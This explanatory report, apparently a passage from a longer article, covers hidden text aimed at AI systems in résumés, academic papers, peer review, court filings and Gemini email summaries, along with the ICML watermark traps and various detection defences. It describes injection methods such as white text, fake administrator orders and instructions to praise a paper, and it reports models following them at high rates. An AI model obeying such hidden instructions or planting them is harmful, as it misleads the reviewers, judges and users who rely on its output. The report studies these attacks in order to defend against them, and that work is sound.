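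These points count mainly against hidden commands, because a system that extracts only skills and job titles may still pick up a skill listed in hidden text. Peditto objects that anyone who has to hide a keyword must lack the experience to mention it openly. That is often true, but an applicant may have the skill and hide the employer's exact term for it.

Recruiters also point out that a person usually reads the résumé before anyone gets an interview. Tracking systems often strip out the formatting, which makes white text visible. Louis Taylor, a British recruiter, found a hidden command only because he had changed the whole résumé to black type, according to The Star. The applicant, Tom Oliver, who did not get the job, said he only needed to get as far as a human reader.

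Most of the evidence that hidden text fails comes from people whose job is to detect it, and they can count only the attempts they find. ManpowerGroup discovered some hidden prompts only after they had got through. Success stories have the opposite bias, because people whose hidden text did nothing have little reason to post about it. One graduate told The New York Times that she had received one interview from about 60 applications, then six from about 30 after adding hidden prompts. But she sent the two sets of applications at different times and probably to different employers, and nobody knows how many of those employers used AI to screen her.

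Stranger results are easier to trace to the hidden text, as with the word "cow" in Narayanan's biography. Dodds mentions people who say they got recruiting bots to send them a recipe for flan, or messages written as poetry in capital letters. Peditto accepts that unsophisticated scanners and bots on LinkedIn can be fooled. The evidence lacks a controlled test on the commercial systems that large employers use.

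The consequences of being caught are better established. Natalie Park, a recruiter at the software company Commercetools, finds hidden text almost every week and rejects the applicants who use it. People Matters described an application for a legal compliance job that contained about 1,500 characters of white text. Some managers are more forgiving, and Taylor said a few admired the ingenuity.

Automatic rejection can also punish the wrong person. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers on the hireEZ study, told Kingery that some applicants may have used a template without knowing it contained hidden text. Leaming said recruiters and résumé-sending services, which can profit when an application succeeds, might add it. Barach recommends passing flagged résumés and the evidence to a person, which would at least give the applicant a chance to explain.

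## Hidden text in academic papers

In 2009 two computer scientists, Joeran Beel and Bela Gipp, hid words in one of their own research papers to see whether the academic search engine Google Scholar would index them. Unlike a publisher's library, Google Scholar collects PDF files from other websites, including researchers' own. Beel and Gipp had earlier published advice on making papers easier for academic search engines to find, and critics had complained that the advice would teach researchers to cheat.

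In *Academic search engine spam and Google Scholar’s resilience against it* (2010), Beel and Gipp described hiding words in a paper in three places. They put white text on the first page, text in a layer behind the visible text, and tiny white text in a graphic that was also behind it. A conference accepted the paper, and the engineering society IEEE published it without noticing the hidden words. About two months later, Google Scholar indexed the paper, including those words, so people searching for them could find the paper even though it had little to do with them.

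They also altered their own published papers and made new ones with a program that generates nonsense computer science papers.

| What Beel and Gipp did | How Google Scholar responded |
|---|---|
| Added visible and hidden keywords to published papers | Indexed the altered copies and grouped them with the originals |
| Added keywords to the PDF's metadata | Ignored them |
| Added references to published papers | Counted them, which raised the cited papers' rankings |
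| Put a Viagra advertisement in a paper | Made the altered copy the main download |
| Posted six nonsense papers on a university website | Ignored them until one also appeared on Academia.edu, a site for sharing papers |
| Published 14 nonsense papers as a book | Listed all 14 and counted their citations of about 100 papers |

The hidden words made papers appear in more searches, but Beel and Gipp did not report how high those papers ranked. The rises in ranking they reported came from false citations, which help a paper much as links help a web page. They called the work a proof of concept and concluded that Google Scholar was far easier to spam than Google's web search, which by then had been penalising sites for hidden text for years.

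Colleagues told Beel and Gipp that researchers would rarely risk hiding text in their papers. Researchers publish under their own names and could lose their reputations, while a web spammer who gets caught can register a new address within seconds. Beel and Gipp accepted that most researchers are honest but expected some to try anyway. They looked for rules against invisible text at IEEE, Springer and ACM, three major computer science publishers, and found none.

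### Instructions to AI reviewers

Journals and conferences usually ask other researchers to review a paper before accepting it. Some reviewers now hand part of the work to a chatbot. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) cites an estimate that AI systems had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the sentences in reviews for AI conferences after ChatGPT came out. An author who suspects that a reviewer will use a chatbot has a reason to write for the chatbot too.

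Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) found 17 papers on arXiv, a public archive where researchers post work before peer review, containing hidden instructions to give them good reviews. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Japan, South Korea and China. Nature then found 18 such papers, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine. Nature's institution count is probably so much higher because it covered all authors, while Nikkei's covered only lead authors.

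Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, also found 18 papers and sorted their instructions into four types. Ten papers asked for a positive review, and two of these also asked the model not to mention weaknesses. Three asked the model to recommend acceptance, and two combined both requests. The other three outlined the whole review, listing the strengths to praise and a few trivial faults to mention, such as the formatting of figures. A review that followed such an outline would have looked more balanced than one with no criticism, giving an editor less reason to doubt it.

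Seven of the papers contained identical sentences. Lin takes this as a sign that authors were copying from one another rather than each devising the trick.

The 18 papers are a minimum, because Lin searched for known phrases, as Google later did in its scan of the web. Authors also have no reason to leave the text in a public copy, since they could add it to the version they send for review, which only the reviewers and organisers see, and delete it before posting the paper elsewhere. Lin found no examples on four other preprint archives or in any published paper.

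Published examples came to light in November 2026. *‘Give this paper a good review’* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reported that Taylor & Francis had retracted a paper from *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* that contained a hidden instruction to AI reviewers. The authors confirmed adding it to a revised manuscript, according to *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026). The instruction was in white one-point type in the data availability statement. The journal published the paper with the instruction still in it, and the investigation began only after Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University, raised the matter publicly.

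Retraction Watch also described a preprint with the instruction hidden in a figure, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. The instruction was to write a balanced review that came out in the paper's favour. Nick Brown, who looks for errors and misconduct in research, found it by opening the PDF and searching for the word "ignore". The journal's version doesn't contain the text, which fits Lin's suspicion that published copies conceal how often authors do this.

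### The authors' defence

The authors whom Nikkei exposed disagreed about whether they had done anything wrong. A professor at KAIST, a South Korean university, called the practice unacceptable and said that one of the papers would be withdrawn, according to The Decoder. Waseda University in Japan responded that the text was aimed at "lazy reviewers" who used AI. Many journals and conferences forbid reviewers to give manuscripts to chatbots, so on this account the hidden text was a trap for reviewers who broke the rules.

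Lin replied that a real trap would not benefit the person who set it. It could, for example, tell the model to review a different paper, which would expose the reviewer without improving the author's chances. The instructions in all 18 papers instead benefited their authors. The trap was also unlikely to catch anyone, because an author who received a glowing review had little reason to report it, and the editors did not know there was anything to look for.

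Lin classifies the hidden text as a questionable research practice, a category of misconduct less serious than fabricating data or plagiarism. The label implies no particular motive, which seems right for authors who may have pasted in a sentence they had seen elsewhere. Lin adds that institutions could judge a case more harshly if the deception was provable and had changed an editor's decision.

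The authors' complaint about reviewers has more merit than their defence. Moody's *Is Including Hidden AI Prompts In Academic Papers Gaming The Peer Review* quotes a researcher named Poisot, who submits papers hoping for comments from peers and could upload them to ChatGPT without anyone's help. If reviewers only upload the papers to ChatGPT, Poisot wrote, "the entire social contract of peer review is gone."

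*Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* (Gans, 2025) suggests that hidden instructions might also do some good, whatever the intent behind them. In its economic model, reviewers choose between reading a paper and asking an AI. If journals catch some but not all hidden instructions, only authors with weak papers find them worth the risk. Catching one then suggests that the paper is weak, and reviewers read more papers themselves because they can't fully trust the AI.

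In the model, this benefit exists only while AI reviews are easy to produce but not accurate enough. Once they are reasonably good, the best policy in the model is to detect manipulation strictly and let the AI do the reviewing. AI reviews may already be that good. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found them better than those of well-paid human experts by every measure they could construct.

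### How much the instructions change a review

*How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* (Torrielli, Locci and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,600 experiments on papers published before November 2022 at NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading AI conferences. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Google's Gemini in 86%. Instructions near the start of a paper consistently had more influence than later ones.

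The group then published a larger study in Scientometrics in July 2026. It tested five types of instruction in three positions in 100 real papers, and repeated runs brought the total to 42,000 outputs, according to Search Engine Journal. Instructions to steer the review in the paper's favour, refuse the task or send the reviewer to an outside web address all succeeded more than 98% of the time on the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini tested.

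How much a successful hidden instruction helps an author depends on what the model would have written without it. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated*, used a wide range of models to produce 1,000 reviews of papers from ICLR 2024. Very simple hidden instructions pushed acceptance as high as 100%, but many of the models favoured acceptance more than 95% of the time without them. With those models, hidden text could add less than five percentage points. Real conferences are much stricter than this. ICML, another leading AI conference, accepted 26.6% of its submissions in 2026.

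Collu and colleagues encountered the same problem in *Publish to Perish* (2025) when they tested an instruction hidden in a real preprint. The model ignored the part about leaving out weaknesses. It wrote a positive review, but it gave the paper a very high rating even without the hidden text. The reviewer's own request can also matter. When Lin explicitly asked a model for critical comments, the hidden instructions made no difference.

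The effect was far larger in a simulation where the models began by rejecting the paper. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, a study in JAMA Network Open, tested three small models (Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini) on four versions of one urology paper. Three versions had a flaw in the methods, results or discussion, and the fourth had none. The models reviewed the versions with and without hidden text, 30 times in each condition.

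Acceptance rose from 0% to between 99.2% and 100%, according to Journal Metrics, a blog about academic publishing. Tomorrow's Publisher reports that this happened only in some conditions. It also reports that the models became worse at spotting the flaws and that telling them to be strict did not reliably help. All three models are now old, and the study used a single paper, so the exact rates may not hold for newer models or other papers.

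These results suggest that hidden text most helps papers that a model would otherwise reject, whose authors also have the most to gain. None of the experiments measured whether hidden text led a real editor to accept a paper. An editor normally has several reviews, and hidden text affects only those for which the reviewer used AI.

Authors may be able to influence AI reviewers without hidden text. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) reworded papers' abstracts to get a better review from an AI without changing the science. The strongest method succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the AI had first recommended rejection. It raised ratings on a 10-point scale by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini.

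Rewording a 10-page conference paper took about five minutes and cost about $1. Rewording succeeds less often than the most effective hidden instructions, but the author runs almost no risk because the result looks like ordinary editing. Lin recommends that journals compare a manuscript's page image with its extracted text, as one of the résumé detectors does. This comparison would detect white text but not a reworded abstract.

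### How conferences catch AI reviews

Conference organisers have begun to hide their own instructions in the papers they send to reviewers. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar, Lakkaraju and Shah, 2025) describes the method. The organisers choose a distinctive phrase or an invented citation as a watermark, and hide an instruction in the PDF that tells a language model to include it in the review. If a reviewer uploads the file to a language model and copies the answer, the organisers can search the review for the watermark.

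ICML used this method in 2026 on 24,661 submissions. Its main track had two policies for reviewers. The conservative policy banned language models entirely. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on the conservative policy. Reviewers stated which policy they preferred, and those who asked for the permissive one did not have to work under the conservative one.

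Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) reported the organisers' results in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. The organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model. They deleted those reviews and removed the 51 reviewers who had more than half of their reviews flagged. Many ICML reviewers are authors who must review in return for submitting a paper. If such a reviewer had broken the ban, the organisers also rejected the paper, which affected 497 submissions, or about 2%.

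Penalties that severe make it important not to accuse honest reviewers. The organisers drew two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, which allows about 14.4 billion different pairs. If an honest review happened to contain 20 phrases from the list, those would form 190 pairs, and the chance that one of them was the paper's own pair would be about one in 76 million. ICML had roughly 80,000 reviews, so even one accidental match was very unlikely. A person also checked every flagged review, because a reviewer who had noticed the hidden text might have quoted it to report it.

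The method misses many more cases than it wrongly flags. Agarwal and colleagues say it may catch only the most careless cases, in which someone pastes in the model's answer unchanged. In their tests before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. Torrielli's group tested a different watermark, in which the model swaps some Latin letters for identical-looking Cyrillic ones. It worked 94% of the time on ChatGPT and 88% on Gemini, according to Search Engine Journal. A model that had learned to ignore instructions in documents would ignore these traps as well as dishonest authors' hidden prompts.

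An anonymous survey suggests how many violations ICML missed. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,486 responses from reviewers and the people who supervised them. Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5% said they had used a language model anyway. Of those under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one prohibited use. The survey counted any use, including some that would leave no watermark, and the respondents may not be typical.

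ICML assigned the policy at random for some papers and reviewers. Among these, acceptance rates were 27.0% under one policy and 26.5% under the other, and average scores were almost identical. So many reviewers ignored their policy that the comparison is weak evidence of what full compliance would do. But it provides no evidence that the ban improved decisions, so the main reasons left to enforce it are confidentiality and keeping agreements.

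### Present rules and the case against traps

Kim and colleagues found that most large computing conferences either ban reviewers from using language models or allow limited uses. The table's entries for journal publishers date from July 2025.

| Venue | Rule on AI in reviewing |
|---|---|
| ICML 2026, conservative policy | No use at any stage |
| ICML 2026, permissive policy | Help with understanding papers and polishing reviews, but not with judging |
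| ICLR 2026 | Reviewers must disclose any use and answer for the output |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Background research only; no uploading of papers |
| AAAI-26 | The organisers added one labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers |
| Elsevier and Cell Press journals | No use |
| Springer Nature and Wiley journals | Limited use, with disclosure |

ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that if reviewers break the policy, all submissions on which they are an author can be rejected. ICLR also penalises reviewers who break its rules, and it rejects papers whose authors used a language model extensively without saying so. ICML forbids authors to hide instructions in their papers, but its organisers hid instructions in every submission.

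NeurIPS followed ICML's example in the summer of 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reported that some NeurIPS reviewers objected. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that a trap "that presumes bad faith" damages the relationship that peer review depends on. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that would not solve the bigger problems with peer review. She thought reviewers were getting too much of the blame because they are the most visible part of the system.

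Nihar Shah, who helped develop the method and was responsible for scientific integrity at ICML, said researchers there had shown "overwhelming support" for it. Shah thought people were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI reviews without any effort. Shah has an obvious interest in the method, and the complaints about NeurIPS came from individual reviewers on social media, so neither Shah's account nor the complaints are a good measure of what most researchers think.

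The organisers' text is easier to defend than the authors' because it doesn't favour any paper. The phrase it is designed to elicit has no bearing on the verdict, and at ICML it led to penalties only for people who had agreed to a ban. That meets Lin's standard for a genuine trap, which Lin recommends that journals use. This doesn't answer Auer's objection, which concerns how reviewers feel about being tested rather than whether the test is fair to authors.

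A more practical objection is that a trap can hurt innocent authors. Auer sometimes converts papers from PDF to Word before reading them, which made some of the hidden text visible. He assumed the first paper's authors had planted it, so he marked the paper for rejection. He changed his mind only after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading a discussion of it on Reddit. Other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason without learning who wrote the text.

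The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that it had written to every reviewer who noticed the prompts and asked them not to penalise the papers. That does not help if a reviewer gives a low score without mentioning the prompts. Telling all reviewers about the hidden text in advance would have avoided the confusion, but the committee said it could not discuss the prompts in detail without making them less effective. ICML's method was public for almost the whole review period and still caught 506 people, which suggests that the loss of effectiveness from disclosure is tolerable.

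## Hidden instructions in court filings

Matthew Elliott, who represented himself in a Connecticut court, also called his hidden text a check on other people's use of AI. He sued the New York Bariatric Group, which performs weight-loss surgery, in October 2025, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. The court's chief clerk later refused his request for a default, a ruling against a party that has missed a required step such as answering the complaint. On 24 July 2026, Elliott filed a "Final and Conclusive Motion for Default" that contained instructions to any AI model reading it. The instructions were in white three-point type, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*.

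The instructions told the model to agree with the motion and to help overturn the clerk's refusal. They appeared under the heading and again at the end, and Elliott put a shorter version in a second filing that day.

Judge Walter Spader Jr. found the hidden instructions because he was reading the two filings on paper and noticed odd stretches of white space, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026). White text leaves no ink on a printed page but still takes up space. Spader thought Elliott had repeated the instructions so that a model would read them several times. The repetition must also have made the gaps bigger.

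### More hidden text after the warning

On 31 July Spader ordered Elliott to explain at a hearing on 4 August why the court should not sanction him, and warned the parties about concealing text. Elliott knew of the order, because he emailed the defendant's lawyers about the hearing that afternoon. He then hid text in three more filings, which QLS Proctor's *Self-rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026) dates to 3 and 4 August.

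One filing contained a line of nonsense. Another, filed on the morning of the hearing, contained a greeting expressing hope that the reader could not see it. The third contained a hidden link to a scene from the cartoon SpongeBob SquarePants. Some accounts describe the video as a horror film because Spader did not open the link and Elliott told him it led to a Nosferatu video.

At the hearing Elliott said he had meant to put the instructions only in the first filing and had copied part of them into the second by mistake. He said the later messages were a joke. Spader's decision of 6 August, which Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) quotes at length, ended Elliott's right to file electronically, so he must now bring every document to the clerk's office on paper. He paid no fine, and his case continues.

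Spader acknowledged that none of the later messages gave an AI an instruction, but they seem to have mattered more to the penalty than the original instructions did. *When the Filing Talks to the Machine* (Kumar and Kumar, 2026) quotes him as saying that a first offence might have earned a "no harm, no foul" sanction, but repeating it after a warning called for a firmer one.

Elliott objected that the clerk would scan his paper filings, so light grey text could still end up in the court's files. He is right that paper does not rule out all hidden text. White text disappears when printed because it leaves no ink for the scanner to pick up. Very pale grey text might survive printing and scanning, though a person who looked closely could see it too. The sanction therefore blocks the easiest method and makes the others riskier.

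### Why the attempt was enough

The hidden instructions had no effect on the ruling. Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings, and Spader read a printed copy of the motion and denied it on its merits, according to Zeller's *First U.S. Court Sanctions a Litigant for Hiding AI Instructions*. Spader therefore had to decide whether instructions that influenced nobody were misconduct, and if so, under what rule.

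Connecticut had adopted a rule on generative AI weeks earlier. Section 4-9 of its Practice Book, the state's court rules, took effect on 23 June 2026 and requires people who use AI in their filings to verify the citations, legal authorities and evidence it produces. The rule addresses invented cases, a problem courts already knew well. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that on 9 June the Connecticut Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer over AI-fabricated citations. However, the duty to verify a model's output does not cover someone who tampers with its input.

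Spader found no earlier American decision on hidden instructions to an AI. He relied on the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings, the duty of candour and the certification of good faith that everyone makes when filing a document. By 31 July the court had warned Elliott in writing, so he could not have excused what he did after that date by arguing that no rule mentioned hidden text.

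Spader reasoned that a filing is addressed to both the judge and the opposing party, and that its integrity depends on readers seeing what the filer wrote. He compared hidden text to an ex parte communication, a message to the judge that the other side has no chance to answer. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes the central sentence, "The wrong lies in the attempt". Spader also compared hidden text to a concealed falsehood, which remains improper even if the intended victim never reads it.

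American courts in the meta-tag suits had asked whether hidden words were likely to confuse or divert customers, but Spader did not need to find any effect on a reader. His approach has a practical advantage, because influence would be hardest to prove for the instructions that worked. If a hidden instruction did slant a summary, the summary would not show why, and the judge might never suspect anything.

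The comparison to ex parte communication is less convincing than the point about candour. Elliott's opponent received the same file as the court and could have found the hidden text by selecting everything on the page. The comparison also fits only if the message was for the court, but Elliott addressed any AI that read the motion, which could have included one used by the defendant's lawyers. Misleading an opponent's software is not secretly communicating with a judge. The duty not to deceive covers both, and Spader's finding extended to a tool that any reader might use.

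### Elliott's claim that he was auditing the court

Elliott told the court he was a "dutiful citizen" auditing its AI systems. He wanted to know whether anyone was reading his filings, because some of the orders consisted only of the word "DENIED" and he believed that earlier rulings were wrong. He later wrote to 404 Media that if the court had no AI system, nobody would ever discover the instruction, and if it had one, the instruction would confirm that the system had processed the document.

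Elliott's argument omits the fact that a person found the text without AI. He also assumes that a model's response to the instruction would reveal that the court had used AI. 404 Media uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling, and ChatGPT ruled against Elliott. When the reporters asked whether the filing contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT said it had noticed the instruction and ignored it. This was a single test, and a model's account of what it noticed earlier is not reliable. But a court that used ChatGPT this way could have sent Elliott another order reading "DENIED", and he would not have learned that it had used AI.

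Elliott's instruction asked for a ruling in his favour, which a judge could have granted without using AI, so he would not have learned much from success either. A better test would have asked for an odd phrase with no bearing on the outcome, like the phrases ICML hid in papers to catch reviewers who used chatbots. Lin had made the same objection to authors who called their hidden review prompts traps.

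Spader did not believe the explanation. He pointed out that Elliott could have raised the court's possible use of AI in visible text. That would have been fairer to the other side, though it might not have gotten Elliott an answer.

Elliott's worry had some basis. A losing party cannot tell from a one-word order who or what read the motion, and Techdirt notes that courts are increasingly adopting AI tools that summarise documents. Spader used Google's Gemini to translate a foreign ruling for the decision, and AI features in the legal database Westlaw to check his authorities. He disclosed both uses and said the judgment remained his own.

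### The Brazilian lawyers

The ruling that Spader had translated came from the 3rd Labour Court of Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará. On 12 May 2026 the court punished two lawyers for a hidden command in the document that opened their client's case, a worker's claim against an employer for overtime, severance pay and other money. OAB-MT, the Mato Grosso branch of Brazil's bar association, published an article calling this the country's first public precedent for punishing lawyers over prompt injection.

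The command, in white text on a white background, told an AI to contest the claim only superficially and not to challenge the supporting documents. The court's own AI system, Galileu, flagged the command while the judge was reviewing the document, according to JetStream Security, a company that sells AI security products.

According to Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), the judge held that the lawyers had offended the dignity of the judicial process and fined them jointly 10% of the R$842,500.87 claim, or about R$84,250. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*, which covered the ruling only in November, converts this to $16,000. The judge also referred the lawyers for professional discipline. Bush and Gray, who discussed both rulings in September, mention no appeal against either.

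The wording suggests that the instruction was meant for a chatbot used by the employer's lawyer, although many accounts say the lawyers who hid it were trying to manipulate the court's AI. The instruction was to contest the claim badly. Since contesting a claim is the defendant's job, this makes the most sense if the employer's lawyer was going to give the document to a chatbot and ask for a defence. Elias, Matias Advogados likewise describe it as an attempt to obtain a superficial defence. The command might still have affected Galileu, the court's AI, which could have treated it as a reason to examine the documents less closely.

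The employer did not file a defence or attend the hearing, so the command had no defence to weaken. The worker won part of the claim anyway. Like Spader, the Brazilian judge punished an attempt that had changed nothing. The heavier penalty is easier to justify because lawyers wrote the command, and they had training and professional duties to the court that Elliott lacked.

### When a court does use AI

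Lerer writes in *When Text Became a Weapon* that Galileu is an official system, developed by one of Brazil's regional labour courts and then introduced elsewhere by the national council for labour courts, under formal resolutions on AI in the judiciary. A Brazilian lawyer therefore has less need to hide text to find out whether such courts use AI, so Elliott's excuse would be weaker there.

Hidden text could also do real damage in a court that uses AI to process filings. A year before the Connecticut case, the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel warned in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* that a hidden instruction might slant an AI assistant's summary of a brief, or affect software that checks filings for compliance with the rules or ranks them by urgency. The comparison with an ex parte communication is then almost literal, because one party has sent a message into the court's decision-making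 that neither the judge nor the other party can see.

Software can also make detection more reliable. Spader found Elliott's text because he happened to be reading on paper and noticed a gap. He might have missed the same white text in a normal margin, but a program can check the text of every filing. Galileu's success in one case does not show how often it succeeds, however, because a command it missed would probably not appear in any ruling. According to Techdirt, lawyers who tried similar tricks on several AI models found that some caught the hidden text and others did not.

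A technical note from CIJMG (2026), a research centre of the courts in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, treats hidden prompts as deliberate procedural fraud. It describes the judge's own conduct as the most effective barrier and recommends uninterrupted human control. That advice helps only if the judge reads the original filing. A judge who carefully checks a slanted summary for errors of logic may still not notice that an argument is missing. Reading the original would not expose white text, but it would let the judge see what the summary had left out.

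### Further cases and rules

In another Brazilian case, the bar association in the state of Rondônia provisionally suspended a lawyer in June 2026 who was under investigation for allegedly hiding commands in a court filing. Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026) reports that the association's president acted before receiving the court's formal notice, citing the seriousness of the facts and the public reaction. The suspension was a precaution, not a finding of guilt, and still needed the approval of the association's council.

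Brazilian courts have also begun to adopt common guidance. In July the state court of Acre endorsed the Minas Gerais note, which classes the hidden prompt as a new form of bad-faith litigation. Tribunal de Justiça do Acre's *Nota Técnica 24/2026* (2026) also adopted a federal appeals court's security protocol against prompt injection in legal work. Connecticut's new rule, by contrast, covers only what AI produces, so Spader's decision rests on older, more general duties.

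Bush and Gray argue that a lawyer who hid instructions in a filing could face sanctions under the American federal rule on signed court papers, as well as under professional rules on candour and fairness. They add that a lawyer who relies on an AI summary without checking it may fail in the duty of competence if an opponent's hidden text has distorted the summary. Spader gave the same warning about witness statements, expert reports and evidence produced by opponents.

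Hidden text might matter even more in patent applications. The US Patent and Trademark Office charges applicants extra if they do not submit the main text as a Word file, and its examiners search with AI tools. Bush and Gray report no actual case, but they point out that the office could not easily copy Spader's remedy, because it charges a fee for filing on paper. It could instead reject the document or end the proceeding. The patent would be unenforceable if a court later found that the applicant had intended to deceive the office and that the patent would not otherwise have been granted. The applicant would not necessarily be to blame for hidden instructions in the file, because a competitor could plant them in an older document and submit it as evidence against the application.

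## Which defences carry over from search engines to language models

Software can find white text like Elliott's by comparing the words in a file with those visible on the rendered page, so a judge doesn't have to notice gaps on a printed page. Wu and Davison similarly compared copies of web pages to catch cloaking. Comparing the file with the rendered page can expose hidden keywords, claims and commands because the method doesn't depend on the text's meaning.

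### Comparing the file with the rendered page

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that makes this comparison for PDFs and web pages. The tool first searches each block of text for wording similar to ten typical phrases, such as a request for a positive review. If it finds a match, it turns that part of the page into an image and reads the letters in it with optical character recognition (OCR). Words in the file that OCR can't find in the image count as hidden. The tool needs no list of hiding methods, so it even caught text in a doctored font that drew every letter as a blank.

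Murray collected 119 real documents containing prompts, and the tool found the hidden text in all 113 where the prompt was invisible. Murray had found the documents by searching for phrases much like the tool's own, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears. Among 3,257 papers accepted by ICML in 2025, the tool flagged three (about 0.092%), all false alarms. ICML's organisers had reported finding hidden prompts in accepted papers, so either the papers' authors had since removed them or the tool missed them.

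The tool took an average of 68 seconds per paper on a laptop. That is acceptable for a journal but too slow for an assistant that opens a web page while the user waits. Khodayari and colleagues allowed 30 seconds for each page's scripts to run before they checked whether its text was visible. A search engine can render pages when it crawls them, so its users don't have to wait for this step.

Murray's tool checks only text that looks like a prompt. This reduces false alarms, but it would miss a hidden list of programming languages. Barach recommends treating concealment itself as the warning sign, as the résumé detectors do. In Barach's simulation, discarding everything a browser would not display stopped 48 of the 72 attacks without checking their wording. The other 24 match the number of attacks that used visible text, zero-width characters or look-alike letters.

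### The Gemini email demonstration

Figueroa (2025), in *Phishing For Gemini*, describes an attack that can work when a service doesn't remove invisible text. A researcher had reported the flaw to 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that rewards people for finding security problems in AI systems. The email used in the attack contained a passage in white text of zero size, written as if it were an order from an administrator. It instructed Gemini, Google's assistant, to end its summary with a phone number to call and a warning that the user's Gmail password had been stolen.

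When the recipient clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini added the warning, which looked as if it came from Google. The email needed no link or attachment, and someone who opened it to check would have seen only blank space. Figueroa gave no success rate. According to TechBriefly's *How hackers can weaponize Gemini's summary feature* (2025), Google said it was adding protections and had seen no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

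A month earlier, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) had described five protections on top of the model's own training. Most of them did not fit this attack:

- Gemini removed suspicious web addresses from its answers, but the fake warning gave a phone number.
- It asked users to confirm risky actions such as deleting a calendar event, but here it only wrote text.
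- It notified users about attacks that Google's defences had already stopped.
- Classifiers looked for malicious instructions in emails and files, but Google was still introducing them.
- Reminders placed around the email's text told the model to do the user's task and ignore other instructions.

Figueroa recommended removing invisible text before an email reaches the model, but Google's description does not mention this step. Figueroa also suggested telling the model to ignore anything styled to be invisible. That can work only if the model receives the styling, which plain text extraction removes. Another suggestion was to scan summaries for phone numbers and urgent security warnings. This would have caught the fake warning, but it would also flag an accurate summary of a real notice from a bank.

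Google's later account, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), describes a continuing process for defending Workspace, which includes Gmail and Docs. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated tools, paid outside researchers and public reports. It generates variations of each attack and uses them to retrain its detectors and Gemini. In urgent cases, engineers can block a particular attack with a simple rule before retraining. Google then simulates attacks on its products with and without each defence.

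Gavish reports that attacks now succeed less often but gives no figures, and still does not mention removing invisible text. Google may remove it anyway, but outsiders can't tell from what it has published whether Gemini would now ignore the hidden passage or never receive it.

### Harmless hidden text and faint text in images

Some invisible text is legitimate, so removing all of it would cause problems. Newsletters often hide a line of preview text that appears only in the inbox list, and scanned PDFs often have an invisible text layer that makes them searchable. Figueroa suggests automatically isolating emails with hidden elements that contain white or zero-width text, which could catch many ordinary newsletters. Deleting the hidden words only from the model's copy would do less damage, because the recipient would still get the email.

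For a scanned PDF, even that could leave the model with nothing to read. Comparing the text with the image works better, because the words OCR finds in the image match the text. The comparison must also use the text that the model will receive. Murray found that ChatGPT could read text in switched-off PDF layers and beyond the page's edge, while a common extraction program ignored it.

Faint text in images is harder to deal with. Murray's OCR software could read letters with a brightness of 254 on a background of 255, a difference people can't see, so the tool blurs low-contrast areas first to avoid mistaking such letters for visible text. But if the words exist only in a picture, the file contains no text to compare and no font colour to check, and a language model that accepts images might still read them.

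Murray tested OCR software rather than a language model, so the result suggests a possible weakness but doesn't demonstrate a working attack. The same weakness could affect the résumé detector that uses a model to compare the page image with the extracted text. If the model can read letters too faint for a recruiter to see, it may miss that they are hidden.

None of these checks helps with text that people can see, such as the instruction in the betting site's page footer. The defence against visible commands has to come from the model or from how an application presents the document to it.

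### Training, marking and separate channels

Developers can train a model to ignore commands in documents. They put commands into emails, web pages and files, give the model an ordinary task involving those documents, and reward it for completing the task without following the commands. This training needs a steady supply of attacks that work, and Google DeepMind (2025) described an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini to find them.

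An application can also mark which text is untrusted. Google's reminders around an email do this, and so does spotlighting, a Microsoft technique mentioned in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. One version of spotlighting puts an unusual character between the words of a document, so that every part is marked. Marking takes little effort and works with models that the developer cannot retrain. But it relies on the model giving the mark more weight than the text's style, and Ye and colleagues found that the style often had more influence.

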